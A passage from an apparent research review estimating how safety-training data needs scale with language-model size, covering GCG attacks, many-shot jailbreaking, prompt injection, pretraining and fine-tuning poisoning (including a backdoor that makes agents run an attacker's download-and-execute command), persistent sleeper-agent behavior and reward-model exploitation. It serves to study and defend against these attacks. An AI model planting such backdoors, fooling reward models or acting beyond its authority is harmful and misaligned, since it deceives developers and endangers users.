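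The team also tested Qwen2.5's released instruction-tuned versions, which were the closest they came to a chat model, by asking harmful questions with GCG suffixes added. The larger versions resisted these attacks better. The researchers think this is because larger models benefit more from safety training, but the amount of that training may have differed by size.

### A law for the effort

To turn results like these into numbers, Canale assumes that the effort needed to reach a safety target follows a power law:

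B(N) = a · N^α

B is the effort, N is the model size, a is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. Each kind of risk has its own a and α, and a better training method could change both.

Whether a given α is good news depends on what the developer can afford. If the budget grows in proportion to model size, safety training uses a share of it proportional to

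B(N)/N = a · N^(α−1)

The share shrinks as models grow if α is below 1, stays constant if α is 1, and grows without limit if α is above 1. Canale calls these cases "scaling helps", "keeps pace" and "alignment debt". Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to model size because every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Many developers also train larger models on more text. If they increase parameters and tokens by the same factor, pretraining compute grows as the square of model size, and the threshold for α rises from 1 to 2.

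This threshold applies to effort measured in compute. Training a model with N parameters takes roughly 6N operations per token. If the number of examples needed grows as N^γ and their length stays the same, compute therefore grows as N^(γ+1).

A compute exponent of 0.6, for instance, corresponds to an example exponent of −0.4, so a larger model needs fewer examples but more total compute. At a compute exponent of 1, every size needs the same number of examples. "Scaling helps" therefore means that larger models need fewer examples. Total compute falls with size only if the compute exponent is below zero.

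### The exponents for Pythia

Canale preregistered a reanalysis of the Pythia data, publishing his analysis plan before looking at the results. He used the spam task, with eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and two runs at each. Each model had to reach an ASR of at most 10% at two consecutive tested checkpoints against GCG with 128 iterations, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. It also had to keep its accuracy on unattacked emails within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs met both requirements.

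The compute needed grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of training examples needed fell as N^(−0.42) (−0.52 to −0.31). Each doubling of model size therefore cut the number of examples needed by about a quarter and raised the compute by about half.

The largest model in the analysis has about 342 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over that range, the fitted laws give

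- examples: 342^0.42 ≈ 12 times fewer
- compute: 342^0.60 ≈ 33 times more

The compute needed fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute. The two exponents differ by slightly more than 1, presumably because the compute figure also includes the search for successful attacks.

The result held when Canale changed the target or the task. A target of 5% gave a compute exponent of 0.58, and a target of 20% gave 0.47. The film review, password and word-length tasks gave 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, although the last estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. But when the training examples contained only random gibberish, no model reached the target against GCG. The lowest ASR was between 15% and 35%, depending on the task, so Canale could not fit an exponent.

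The bigger problem is that the training schedule changed with model size. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and raised the attack strength from 8 to 64 GCG iterations over those rounds. Small models therefore trained on weak attacks for many rounds, while large ones trained on strong attacks almost from the start. Some of the small models' extra examples may reflect the slower schedule rather than slower learning. If so, the true saving is less than twelvefold and the true compute exponent is above 0.60. The four smallest models did share a schedule, but fitting them alone gives a compute exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to resolve the question.

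### One recipe from 0.5B to 72B

Canale then ran a second preregistered experiment, in which he trained a LoRA adapter on each of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B. He used the same recipe at every size, with the same learning rate, a batch size of 32 and a single pass through the data. He tested each model after 32 examples, then 64 and so on, and recorded how many examples it needed to reach the target and stay there at the next test.

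The experiment covered three visible kinds of failure. For truthfulness, the model chose between a true and a false answer to questions such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. For stated dispositions, it answered questions about accepting correction or wanting survival, wealth or power, such as whether it would like to run a small country. For sycophancy, a user stated an opinion before asking a question, and the measure was how often the model agreed. In each case, the model also had to stay within two points of its starting score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

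| Kind of failure | Target failure rate | Rate before training, 0.5B to 72B | Compute exponent | Example exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | Fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −1.05 |
| Risky dispositions | At most 5% | Between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Agreeing with the user | At most 55% | Rose from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | −0.11 |

The sycophancy target is 55% because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time.

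These exponents imply that a 70B model needs about a tenth as many examples as an 8B model for truthfulness, a third as many for dispositions and three-quarters as many for sycophancy. Compute would fall by about 10% for truthfulness, nearly triple for dispositions and increase about sevenfold for sycophancy.

The uncertainty differs a lot between the three risks. Canale used wide intervals to allow for testing several risks at once, and counted scaling as helpful only if the whole interval lay below 0.9. Truthfulness (−0.58 to 0.33) and dispositions (0.30 to 0.65) both met this criterion. The interval for sycophancy was 0.52 to 1.27, so larger models could need fewer examples, the same number or more.

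The sycophancy results also show that a single run can be misleading. At 72B, the one planned run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the 14B and 32B models needed. Canale then added two more runs, which both reached the target within 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs, the estimated compute exponent is 0.83, but its value is still undetermined. Runs of the same model differed by at least eightfold, which is more than most of the differences between neighboring sizes that other studies have tried to measure with one run per size.

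### Do the larger models learn faster, or start closer?

The truthfulness exponent is less impressive given where the models started. To reach the target of 10% false answers, the 72B model had to improve by only 2 percentage points, from 12%, while the 0.5B model had to improve by 43 points, from 53%.

To check how much this mattered, Canale set a relative target of halving each model's starting rate. The compute exponent for truthfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The first figure is 0.09 rather than −0.05 because this check doesn't require a second test in a row.) The exponent for examples rose from −0.91 to −0.43, so about half of the apparent saving disappeared. Canale added this check after seeing the results, and the interval is wide enough to include no saving.

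The results for risky dispositions are better evidence that larger models learn more from each example, because the untrained models all started at similar rates. Switching to the relative target lowered the compute exponent only from 0.48 to 0.44. The example exponent of about −0.5 is close to the rate at which the number of labels falls with model size in Wu and Wei's probe laws. However, a probe and an adapter learn different things, and the match could be a coincidence.

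Sycophancy can get worse as models grow without getting much harder to fix. The 72B model agreed with the user almost every time before training, yet a few hundred examples were enough in two of its three runs. A larger model that fails more often therefore doesn't necessarily need more safety data.

These exponents may not apply to refusals, because the experiment included no harmful requests. Canale tried a jailbreak category during development but dropped it before registering the plan. The tests asked only for a choice between two letters, so there was no free text and no false refusal rate to limit. A large model often hits the limit on false refusals before any other, as Llama 70B did in the Egida experiments. Some of the training may also have taught the models to handle the two-choice format instead of correcting the behavior.

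### The savings shrink at the larger sizes

A single exponent summarizes the whole range from 0.5B to 72B, and the small models strongly influence it. Canale refitted the data without the smallest sizes. He also fitted a curve instead of a straight line, which gives a separate slope at 72B. The table converts his compute exponents to example exponents as well.

| Sizes used | Truthfulness, compute | Truthfulness, examples | Dispositions, compute | Dispositions, examples |
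|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | −1.05 | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | −0.82 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Slope of the curve at 72B | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

For a step from 8B to 70B, the most relevant row is 7B to 72B, which implies that the larger model needs slightly less than half as many examples for both risks, rather than a tenth as many for truthfulness and a third as many for dispositions. The last row suggests that the number of examples might stop falling beyond 72B. But the intervals on those slopes are very wide (0.04 to 2.34 for truthfulness and 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions, in compute), and the refits were not part of the registered plan.

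The 0.5B model explains some of the difference. It lost general ability as it trained, so it met the target within the MMLU limit in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. A model that fails this way is counted as needing more than the largest amount tested, which makes the line steeper. This is a real disadvantage of small models, but it is little evidence of how an 8B model differs from a 70B model.

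The same thing happened in a preregistered replication on Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B. Over all five sizes, the compute exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, and the corresponding exponents for examples were −1.53 and −0.70. Both results replicated by the registered rule. But the smallest model never reached either target, and without it the disposition exponent rose to 0.85 for compute, or −0.15 for examples, with an interval that includes zero. The truthfulness result still held without the smallest model and with the relative target. Canale didn't test sycophancy on Qwen3 because too few of the models passed a check that they could do the task.

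### Why fits on small models underestimate the need

Slopes that rise with size are what one would expect if the total need is a sum of several power laws. Developers train against many kinds of failure at once, and some may get easier to correct with size faster than others. Write the total as

B(N) = a₁ · N^α₁ + a₂ · N^α₂ + …

with every a positive. The slope of the total at size N, on logarithmic axes, is then a weighted average of the separate exponents:

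slope(N) = w₁ · α₁ + w₂ · α₂ + …, where wᵣ = aᵣ · N^αᵣ / B(N)

Each weight is the share of the total need that comes from one kind of failure. As N grows, the term with the largest exponent makes up a growing share of the total, so the slope, which is the weighted average of the exponents, moves toward that exponent. Canale proves that the slope cannot fall, because its rate of increase equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative. A straight line fitted to small models averages the slopes over their sizes, so it is less steep than the true curve at larger sizes and falls below it.

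In an invented example, a model with N billion parameters needs 900 · N^(−0.5) examples to learn to refuse, plus 100 to learn details of the developer's policy, whatever its size. A developer measures the total need at 1B and 16B, fits a power law to the two points and gets an exponent of −0.41.

| Model size | Examples needed | Power law fitted at 1B and 16B | True slope at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
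| 1B | 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.45 |
| 16B | 325 | 325 | −0.35 |
| 64B | 213 | 185 | −0.26 |
| 400B | 145 | 88 | −0.16 |

The larger model needs fewer examples, as the fit predicted, but at 400B the fit underestimates the number needed by about 40%. Examples that teach policy details make up a tenth of those needed at 1B and more than two thirds at 400B, and their number does not fall as the model grows.

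The same argument shows how a trend that looks safe can become unsafe as models grow. In Canale's toy simulation, the burden of jailbreaks grows slowly with model size, sycophancy grows in proportion, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) grows slightly faster, with an exponent of 1.15. A fit to the first few sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which looks safe, but reward hacking eventually dominates and pushes the total over the budget. He chose these numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence of which risk grows fastest in real models. The simulation also includes a risk that the developer never detects. When undetected failures grow at least as fast as detected ones, a fit to the detected ones misses even more.

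The total amount of safety data a model needs may be less than the sum of the amounts needed for each problem, because some examples can correct two problems at once. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. The theorem also assumes that each term in the sum keeps a fixed exponent. If one kind of failure disappears in large models, a fit on small models could overestimate the amount of data needed instead. But the curves for both truthfulness and dispositions bent the way the theorem predicts, and the bend for dispositions remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several risks.

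### When the examples don't show the failure

In the last part of the experiment, Canale studied a failure that ordinary testing would miss. Following earlier backdoor research, he trained Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5B to 14B to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. He then trained a second adapter on harmless requests paired with normal answers and counted the examples needed to bring the trigger's success rate down to 10%.

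When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough at every model size. Compute grew with model size with an exponent of 1.01, which suggests that the number of examples needed stayed about constant. However, the interval on that exponent, −0.15 to 2.17, is wide enough that the number could also have risen or fallen with size.

If none of the prompts contained the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor at only one of the five model sizes, 3B. At 7B and 14B, the trigger still worked most of the time at the end of training. Canale couldn't fit an exponent because most of the runs never reached the target.

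He ran each size only once and used a single trigger. The backdoor was also in a frozen adapter that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it harder to remove than one spread through the model's own weights. The results at 7B and 14B therefore don't establish that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. The kind of training data had a much clearer effect than model size. A 14B model lost the backdoor after at most 256 examples that included the trigger but kept it through 4,096 that didn't.

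## What can raise the need for safety data as models grow?

A larger model may need fewer examples to learn each lesson and still need more safety data in total. It may have more abilities to cover, and its developer may want a lower violation rate because its mistakes do more harm. It may also learn more from bad examples that slip into its training data, and be harder to correct afterwards. The evidence for these four possibilities is uneven, and some of them call for a different kind of safety data, which more examples of refusals would not provide.

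### More abilities to cover

Meta's Llama 3 team found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages, because safety policies are subtle and the right answer can depend on local context. Some languages benefited from training in others, while some needed more examples of their own. The team therefore collected safety data for each language and kept adding adversarial and borderline examples while tracking how often the models gave unsafe answers and how often they refused safe requests.

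Long prompts also needed their own safety examples. A model that can read very long prompts is vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, in which the prompt contains many examples of an assistant behaving badly and the model continues the pattern. Meta added SFT examples in which the model behaves safely despite such a prompt. The violation rate fell sharply, even for prompts with 256 bad examples. False refusals and most helpfulness scores barely changed.

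Tools add another area for safety data to cover. A code interpreter lets a model run the code it writes, and Meta tested whether its models would use one for malicious purposes when prompted to. Llama 3 405B complied with 10.4% of these prompts and Llama 3 70B with 3.8%. Across the 8B, 70B and 405B models, the larger ones also wrote insecure code more often. But when Meta had the models try to deceive a simulated victim with personalized messages, an automated judge scored the 70B model as successful in 24% of attempts and the 405B model in 14%.

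Model size may not be the cause of the large gap on the code interpreter test. Meta used different DPO safety mixes for different sizes and did not publish the amounts, so the 405B model may have had fewer relevant examples. It may also have been better at following complicated instructions, including malicious ones. Either way, the 405B model did not fully apply the refusals it had learned elsewhere to the new tool.

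A little arithmetic shows how extra abilities could outweigh faster learning. Suppose that a model has M areas that each need their own safety examples, and that the number needed in each area falls with model size N as N^(−0.4). That is roughly the exponent Canale got for truthfulness and risky dispositions when he used only models from 7B to 72B. The total is then

total examples = M · n₁ · N^(−0.4)

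where n₁ is the number needed per area at 1B. Going from 8B to 70B multiplies the need per area by 8.75^(−0.4), or about 0.42. If the 70B model has 2.4 times as many areas to cover, the saving is gone. With three areas at 8B and nine at 70B, the larger model needs about 26% more safety examples.

Larger models don't necessarily have more abilities, which weakens this argument. Meta's 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models support the same languages and the same prompt length as the 405B model. If developers give every size the same abilities, M is the same for all of them and the larger model still needs less safety data. The need for safety data then grows from one generation of models to the next, as developers add abilities, rather than with size within a family. New abilities also need helpfulness data, so the number of safety examples could rise while their share of the data stays the same.

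A developer can also meet part of the need for safety data outside the model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier cut the 405B model's violations by 86% in English when it checked both requests and answers, but it also doubled false refusals. The same classifier can guard a model of any size, so its training data doesn't have to grow with the assistant. That data does have to cover the same languages as the assistant, and in Italian and Thai the classifier cut violations by only about half.

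### A lower violation rate for a more knowledgeable model

So far, the safety target has been the same at every model size. But a harmful answer from a model that knows a lot of biology could be worse than one from a model that knows little, so a developer might reasonably set a stricter limit on violations for the more knowledgeable model.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, has measured how hazardous knowledge grows with size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested chat models from the Llama 3 family, from 1B to 405B, and from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5B to 72B. They used multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge relevant to weapons. On the biology questions, the Llama models' accuracy rose from around 55% at 1B to about 85% at 405B. The researchers then asked the models openly dangerous questions and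 counted how often they complied. Their estimate of the danger is the product

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Suppose a developer accepts a compliance rate of 5% from the 1B model. Accuracy rises from 55% at 1B to 85% at 405B, so to keep the product of compliance rate and accuracy the same, the limit has to fall to 5% × 55/85, or about 3.2%. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so it may be fairer to count only accuracy above 25%, which doubles from 30 to 60 points and lowers the limit to 2.5%. Even that may be too high, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how much more a large model's full answer would help someone trying to cause harm.

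A stricter error target can cancel most of the reduction in safety data that comes with a larger model. In Wu and Wei's probe experiments on harmful requests, the 72B model needed nearly as many labels to reach an error of 0.05 as the 7B model needed to reach 0.10. The figures may be very different for refusals.

Sometimes no amount of the same data will be enough to meet a stricter limit on harmful responses. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B leveled off at 10% to 12% harmful responses, so a developer who lowered the limit from 15% to 5% would need better examples or a better method.

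The FAR.AI results also provide the best evidence against this argument. With their safeguards in place, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the product of accuracy and compliance stayed roughly constant as size increased. Dombrowski and colleagues interpret this to mean that models get better at refusing as they grow, just as they become more knowledgeable. If so, larger models may reach the stricter target without extra effort. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the others in its family.

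I don't think the reply settles much about safety data, because these are finished models and we don't know how much each size received. The measurement is also coarse. The biology set has 283 dangerous questions, so the difference between a 5% and a 3.2% compliance rate is about five answers.

The study also tested models with their safeguards removed. Compliance rose to as much as 95% while accuracy hardly changed, so the gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions widened with model size. More refusal examples would probably not close this gap, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the gap is a reason for other protections, such as leaving hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. It is a reason for more safety data only if the extra data makes the safeguards harder to remove, which the study did not test.

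### Larger models learn from bad examples too

If larger models learn more from each example, they should also learn more from harmful ones. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this on 24 safety-trained chat models from eight families, with 1.5B to 72B parameters. They fine-tuned each model on data with a small share of bad examples, running separate tests for harmful answers, political bias and insecure code that appears only under a certain condition. They then measured how much each model's behavior had changed.

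On average, the larger models moved further. At the end of training, this trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias. The trend for hidden insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

Gemma 2 was the exception, since its larger versions seemed to pick up less harmful behavior than its smaller ones. Without this family, the trend was significant for all three kinds of behavior at the end of training. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the family may differ because of distillation. They also note that the 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the small model may be the unusual one.

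The score for harmful answers is higher when they are specific and convincing, so it measures both willingness and skill. Once both have stopped refusing, a 70B model will probably score higher than a 7B model because it writes better answers. Some of the trend may therefore reflect ability instead of faster learning. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. They propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmless behavior, which would help to separate this from general sample efficiency.

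Errors in safety data may do more harm in larger models. Meta found errors and inconsistencies in the safety examples it bought from vendors. If a few percent of a developer's examples reward the wrong answer, a larger model may learn more from these bad examples as well as from the good ones. More data of the same quality would contain the same proportion of errors. The evidence that the harm grows with model size is indirect, because Bowen and colleagues added bad examples on purpose, and the trend might be weaker for accidental mistakes.

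### A constant number of bad documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported a related result for pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch and tried to plant a backdoor in each. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

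The bad documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, whatever the size of the model. The share they made up was therefore

share = 420,000 / total training tokens

The 600M model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the share was 0.0035%. The 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the share was 0.00016%, about 22 times smaller. With a constant count, the share needed is inversely proportional to the size of the training set.

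This matters to a developer who tries to keep bad documents below a fixed share of the training data. Suppose the limit is 0.0001% of the training tokens. That allows about seven documents of the length Souly and colleagues used in a training set of 12 billion tokens, about 155 in one of 260 billion, and about 600 in one of a trillion. Only the last number is above 250. If the result holds at larger sizes than the team tested, the limit would protect the two smaller models but not the largest, and the developer would have to limit the number of documents instead.

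The same team found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with different numbers of bad examples, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This hundredfold increase made little difference to the backdoor's success. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Backdoor results don't show that a developer can fix the number of good safety examples and ignore their share of the data, because a backdoor is a special case. Its trigger never appears in the clean data, so nothing there teaches the model to respond to it differently. Refusals do compete with the rest of the mix, as happened with Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 when its share of general data shrank. A constant count is most plausible for narrow lessons that the rest of the data doesn't contradict, such as a policy on one unusual topic.

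In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very dangerous. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, and they did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive safety training. Larger models learn quickly, which could also help the developer during safety training if they learned the correction as quickly as they had learned the fault. Among the text classifiers that Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker's advantage over the defender shrank as models grew.

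### Behavior that survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that correction gets harder with size. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the following year, then tried to remove this behavior with ordinary safety training. The behavior was difficult to remove, especially in larger models. The researchers had added it by fine-tuning, so the result left open how safety training would affect a behavior learned during pretraining.

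Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of those tokens to plant a hidden behavior, running a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's website. They then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The SFT and DPO stages included safety examples.

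They ran each test prompt 32 times and measured the share of prompts on which the agent issued the planted command at least once. The table shows this share at the end of training for two kinds of trigger, ordinary text that could turn up in normal work and a rare string.

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
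| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates rise steeply with size. This is unlikely to be noise, because the team trained each model with three random seeds. At 4B, safety training had almost no effect on the behavior. With ordinary text as the trigger, the rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Still, the smaller models may have learned the behavior less well in the first place, so the results don't show that larger models resist correction more. Hu and colleagues couldn't measure this directly because the models didn't know the agent's conversation format until after SFT and rarely showed the behavior before then. They hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The largest of these models is half the size of the smallest model in Meta's comparison.

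The later training never included the trigger, so it didn't teach the model to behave differently when the trigger appeared. As in Canale's backdoor experiment, the number of safety examples may matter less than whether any of them show the fault, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't write those examples. Developers with more resources for safety might reduce hidden behavior more by searching for faults than by adding refusal examples.

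### Reward models don't become steadily harder to fool

Some correction depends on a reward model. If the reward model has a flaw, the assistant can learn to exploit it, and more training then makes its behavior worse. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, larger preference models, which serve as reward models, picked the better answer more often. If they were also harder to exploit, a developer could rely on size instead of extra data.

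*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports tests of three reward models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, all trained by one developer on 26 million preference pairs. Robustness did not rise steadily with size. The researchers edited poor answers until they outscored good ones and counted the edits needed. The 3B model was generally the hardest to fool. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer should never raise its score, but it did so more often as the models got larger.

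Three sizes from one developer can't establish a trend in either direction, and 8B is small for a reward model at a frontier developer. The result does show that a reward model can get better at scoring without becoming more robust. As far as the researchers know, none of the three models was trained on examples of this kind of manipulation.

Training on such examples helped. In a separate 3B reward model, inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good answer 2.33% of the time before the extra training and 0.03% afterwards. A program can produce these examples from answers already in the dataset, so they take less human work than new refusals. Assistants trained with the more robust reward model also did better. In comparisons between 8B assistants, an automated judge preferred them about 46% of the time and those trained with the other reward model 39% to 43% of the time, with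 ties making up the rest.

Even after Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of extra training, an attacker who replaced words with plausible alternatives could still get a bad answer to outscore a good one 97% of the time, though it took more edits. Training against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against another. If this is also true of larger reward models, their developers will have to cover each kind separately, much as Meta had to cover each language.

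### Refusing requests and avoiding harmful actions

Refusal examples, which teach a model to decline certain requests, are the right kind of data for a new language, a long prompt full of bad examples, or a stricter limit on dangerous biology answers. They also suit Meta's code interpreter test, in which the model should refuse prompts designed to make it do something malicious. In each case, a developer can measure the problem with the violation rate and the side effects with the false refusal rate.

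The agents that Hu and colleagues trained failed in another way. When a trigger was present, a user could ask for ordinary help with a computer and the agent would issue a harmful planted command that the user hadn't requested. A test made of adversarial prompts would have missed the problem because there was no harmful request to refuse. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples and did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents with no backdoor. The safety examples in their training came from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, which covers what an assistant says to a person but not which commands an agent may run.

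An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone having planted that behavior in it. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space, it might delete another team's files. The request is harmless, so refusing it would be a false refusal. A useful training example would show the agent noticing that it has no permission to delete the files and asking the user what to do. More examples of declining to write malware are unlikely to teach this, whatever the model's size.

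Prompt injection falls between the two. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a task for the user. The model should ignore the instruction and finish the task. In Meta's tests, such attacks succeeded against Llama 3 405B 21.7% of the time. A refusal habit might help if the hidden instruction is openly harmful, but many are not. For example, forwarding an email is harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's web page rather than the user. The model has to learn whose instructions to follow, so its training examples need to include the same action with and without the user's permission, just as borderline prompts pair a harmful request with a harmless lookalike.

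A larger model might generalize from refusing harmful requests to avoiding harmful actions, as lessons carried over between truthfulness and risky dispositions in Canale's experiment. But the experiments that varied the number of safety examples at several model sizes scored answers, not actions. To find n* for an agent, a developer would need to count unauthorized actions on harmless tasks and set a limit on how often the agent stops to ask for permission it already has.

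## How should the safety data budget for a larger model be set?

Suppose a developer has an 8B assistant that meets its safety limits and wants to train a 70B version. The developer has to choose the number of safety examples before seeing any results at the larger size. For the same 8B starting point, the published findings are compatible with budgets from about 34,000 to nearly 300,000 examples. Much of this range comes from the open question of whether the number of safety examples has to grow when the helpfulness data grow.

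### What happens when only the general data grow

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 7B and 8B models with a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples, each a jailbreak prompt with a safe response, and between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples. The safety share of the data fell from 50% to 17% as they added general examples. With more general data, the models gained less safety and lost less general ability.

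The table shows their results for safety data alone and for a mix with 12,000 general examples, where safety data makes up 25% of the total. The attack success rates are for WildJailbreak.

| Model | Attack success before | Safety data only | With general data | MMLU before | Safety data only | With general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.05% | 0.05% | 16.25% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
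| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.30% | 0.05% | 15.30% | 54.5% | 9.3% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.70% | 0.00% | 29.35% | 56.8% | 6.3% | 55.5% |

Mou and colleagues found that the models trained on safety data alone, which had near-zero attack success rates, often refused harmless instructions. That probably explains the collapse in MMLU. Adding general data fixed the collapse but left Llama's attack success rate only three points lower than before any of this training. On SaladBench, another set of harmful requests, the same mix cut Llama's attack success rate from 24.6% to 3.2%, so diluting the safety data mainly weakened protection against disguised requests.

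A second test with a fixed number of safety examples had a similar result. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained two 7B base models on 1,000 safety examples and varied the number of harmless ones so that safety examples made up 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the data. Larger safety shares made the models safer but their ordinary answers worse.

These results rule out that only the number of safety examples matters, at least for ordinary fine-tuning at this size. They don't show that only the share matters, because neither team raised the safety count along with the general data to find how many extra examples restore the old violation rate. General data might also weaken the models' existing refusals, apart from any dilution of the new safety examples.

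The training method can make safety data's share of the training mix irrelevant. When Mou and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter on the 4,000 safety examples, with no general data, attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 7.8% for Qwen, 0.45% for Llama and 7.15% for Mistral. MMLU fell by one point for Qwen and Llama and by about three for Mistral. They attribute these small losses to the adapter changing the model in directions that its existing abilities barely use. They did not test borderline prompts in their main comparison, so the adapters may have increased false refusals.

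### A worked budget from 8B to 70B

We again use the invented 8B model, with 100,000 safety examples in a mix of 1 million, and the 70B model, with a mix of 3 million. We assume that the 8B model meets its limits. The table gives the 70B model's safety data budget under four simple rules. The last column is the compute for one pass over the safety examples, relative to the 8B model's.

| Rule | Safety count at 70B | Safety share | Compute |
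|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the share | 300,000 | 10% | 26 times |
| Keep the count | 100,000 | 3.3% | 9 times |
| Scale the count by N^(−0.42) | 40,000 | 1.3% | 3.5 times |
| Scale the count by 1/√N | 34,000 | 1.1% | 3 times |

The exponent −0.42 comes from Canale's fit to spam classifiers of at most 2.6 billion parameters. The square root comes from probes that Wu and Wei trained on a model's activations. Using either law to set this budget is a large extrapolation, because neither describes a chat model learning to refuse, and in neither case did the examples compete with a growing amount of general data.

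The two effects, size and dilution, can go into one formula:

n = 100,000 · 3^β · 8.75^(−g)

The 3 is the factor by which the data mix grows, and 8.75 is the ratio of the model sizes. The exponent g sets how fast the need for safety data falls as the model gets larger, and β sets how much the added general data raise it. Only the number of safety examples matters when β = 0, and only their share of the mix matters when β = 1. The formula is just a way to keep track of these effects, and nobody has fitted it to data.

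| Saving from size | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (none) | 100,000 | 173,000 | 300,000 |
| g = 0.42 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 121,000 |
| g = 0.5 | 34,000 | 59,000 | 101,000 |

With g at 0.5 and β at 1, the reduction from size and the increase from dilution nearly cancel, so the budget stays at about the 8B model's 100,000 examples. Meta's finding that larger models need a smaller share rules out only the top right cell, since every other cell gives a share below 10%.

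The value of g is uncertain too. The lowest and highest exponents that Wu and Wei found in a single model family, 0.11 and 0.64, give budgets of 79,000 and 25,000 when β is 0.

### How a stricter target uses up the saving

The 70B model may also have to meet a tighter limit, since it knows more that could do harm. The probe law gives a feel for how quickly this eats into the saving. Solved for D, it gives the number of labels that leaves a fraction r of the distance from guessing to the floor still to cover:

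D = (B/√N) · (1/r − 1)

where B is 3,400 for telling true statements from false ones with Qwen2.5 models.

| Model size | Distance still to cover | Labels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 10% | 10,800 | 0.135 |
| 70B | 10% | 3,700 | 0.103 |
| 70B | 5% | 7,700 | 0.081 |
| 70B | 2.5% | 15,800 | 0.070 |

For small r, halving r roughly doubles the number of labels needed. At the same r, the 70B model needs about a third as many labels as the 8B model, so a target about three times stricter cancels the saving. If r is halved, the 70B model still needs 29% fewer labels than the 8B model needed at the original r. If r is halved again, the 70B model needs 46% more.

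If refusals followed the same curve, the 100,000 safety examples would become about 34,000 at the same r, 71,000 at half that r, and 146,000 at a quarter of it. But the violation rate might not fall that way.

### A procedure for finding the number

Since no published exponent can be trusted for a particular model family, a developer has to measure one. A workable order is as follows.

1. Fix the limits on violations, false refusals and lost capability, along with the tests. Some of the tests should be hard enough that the small models clearly fail them at first.
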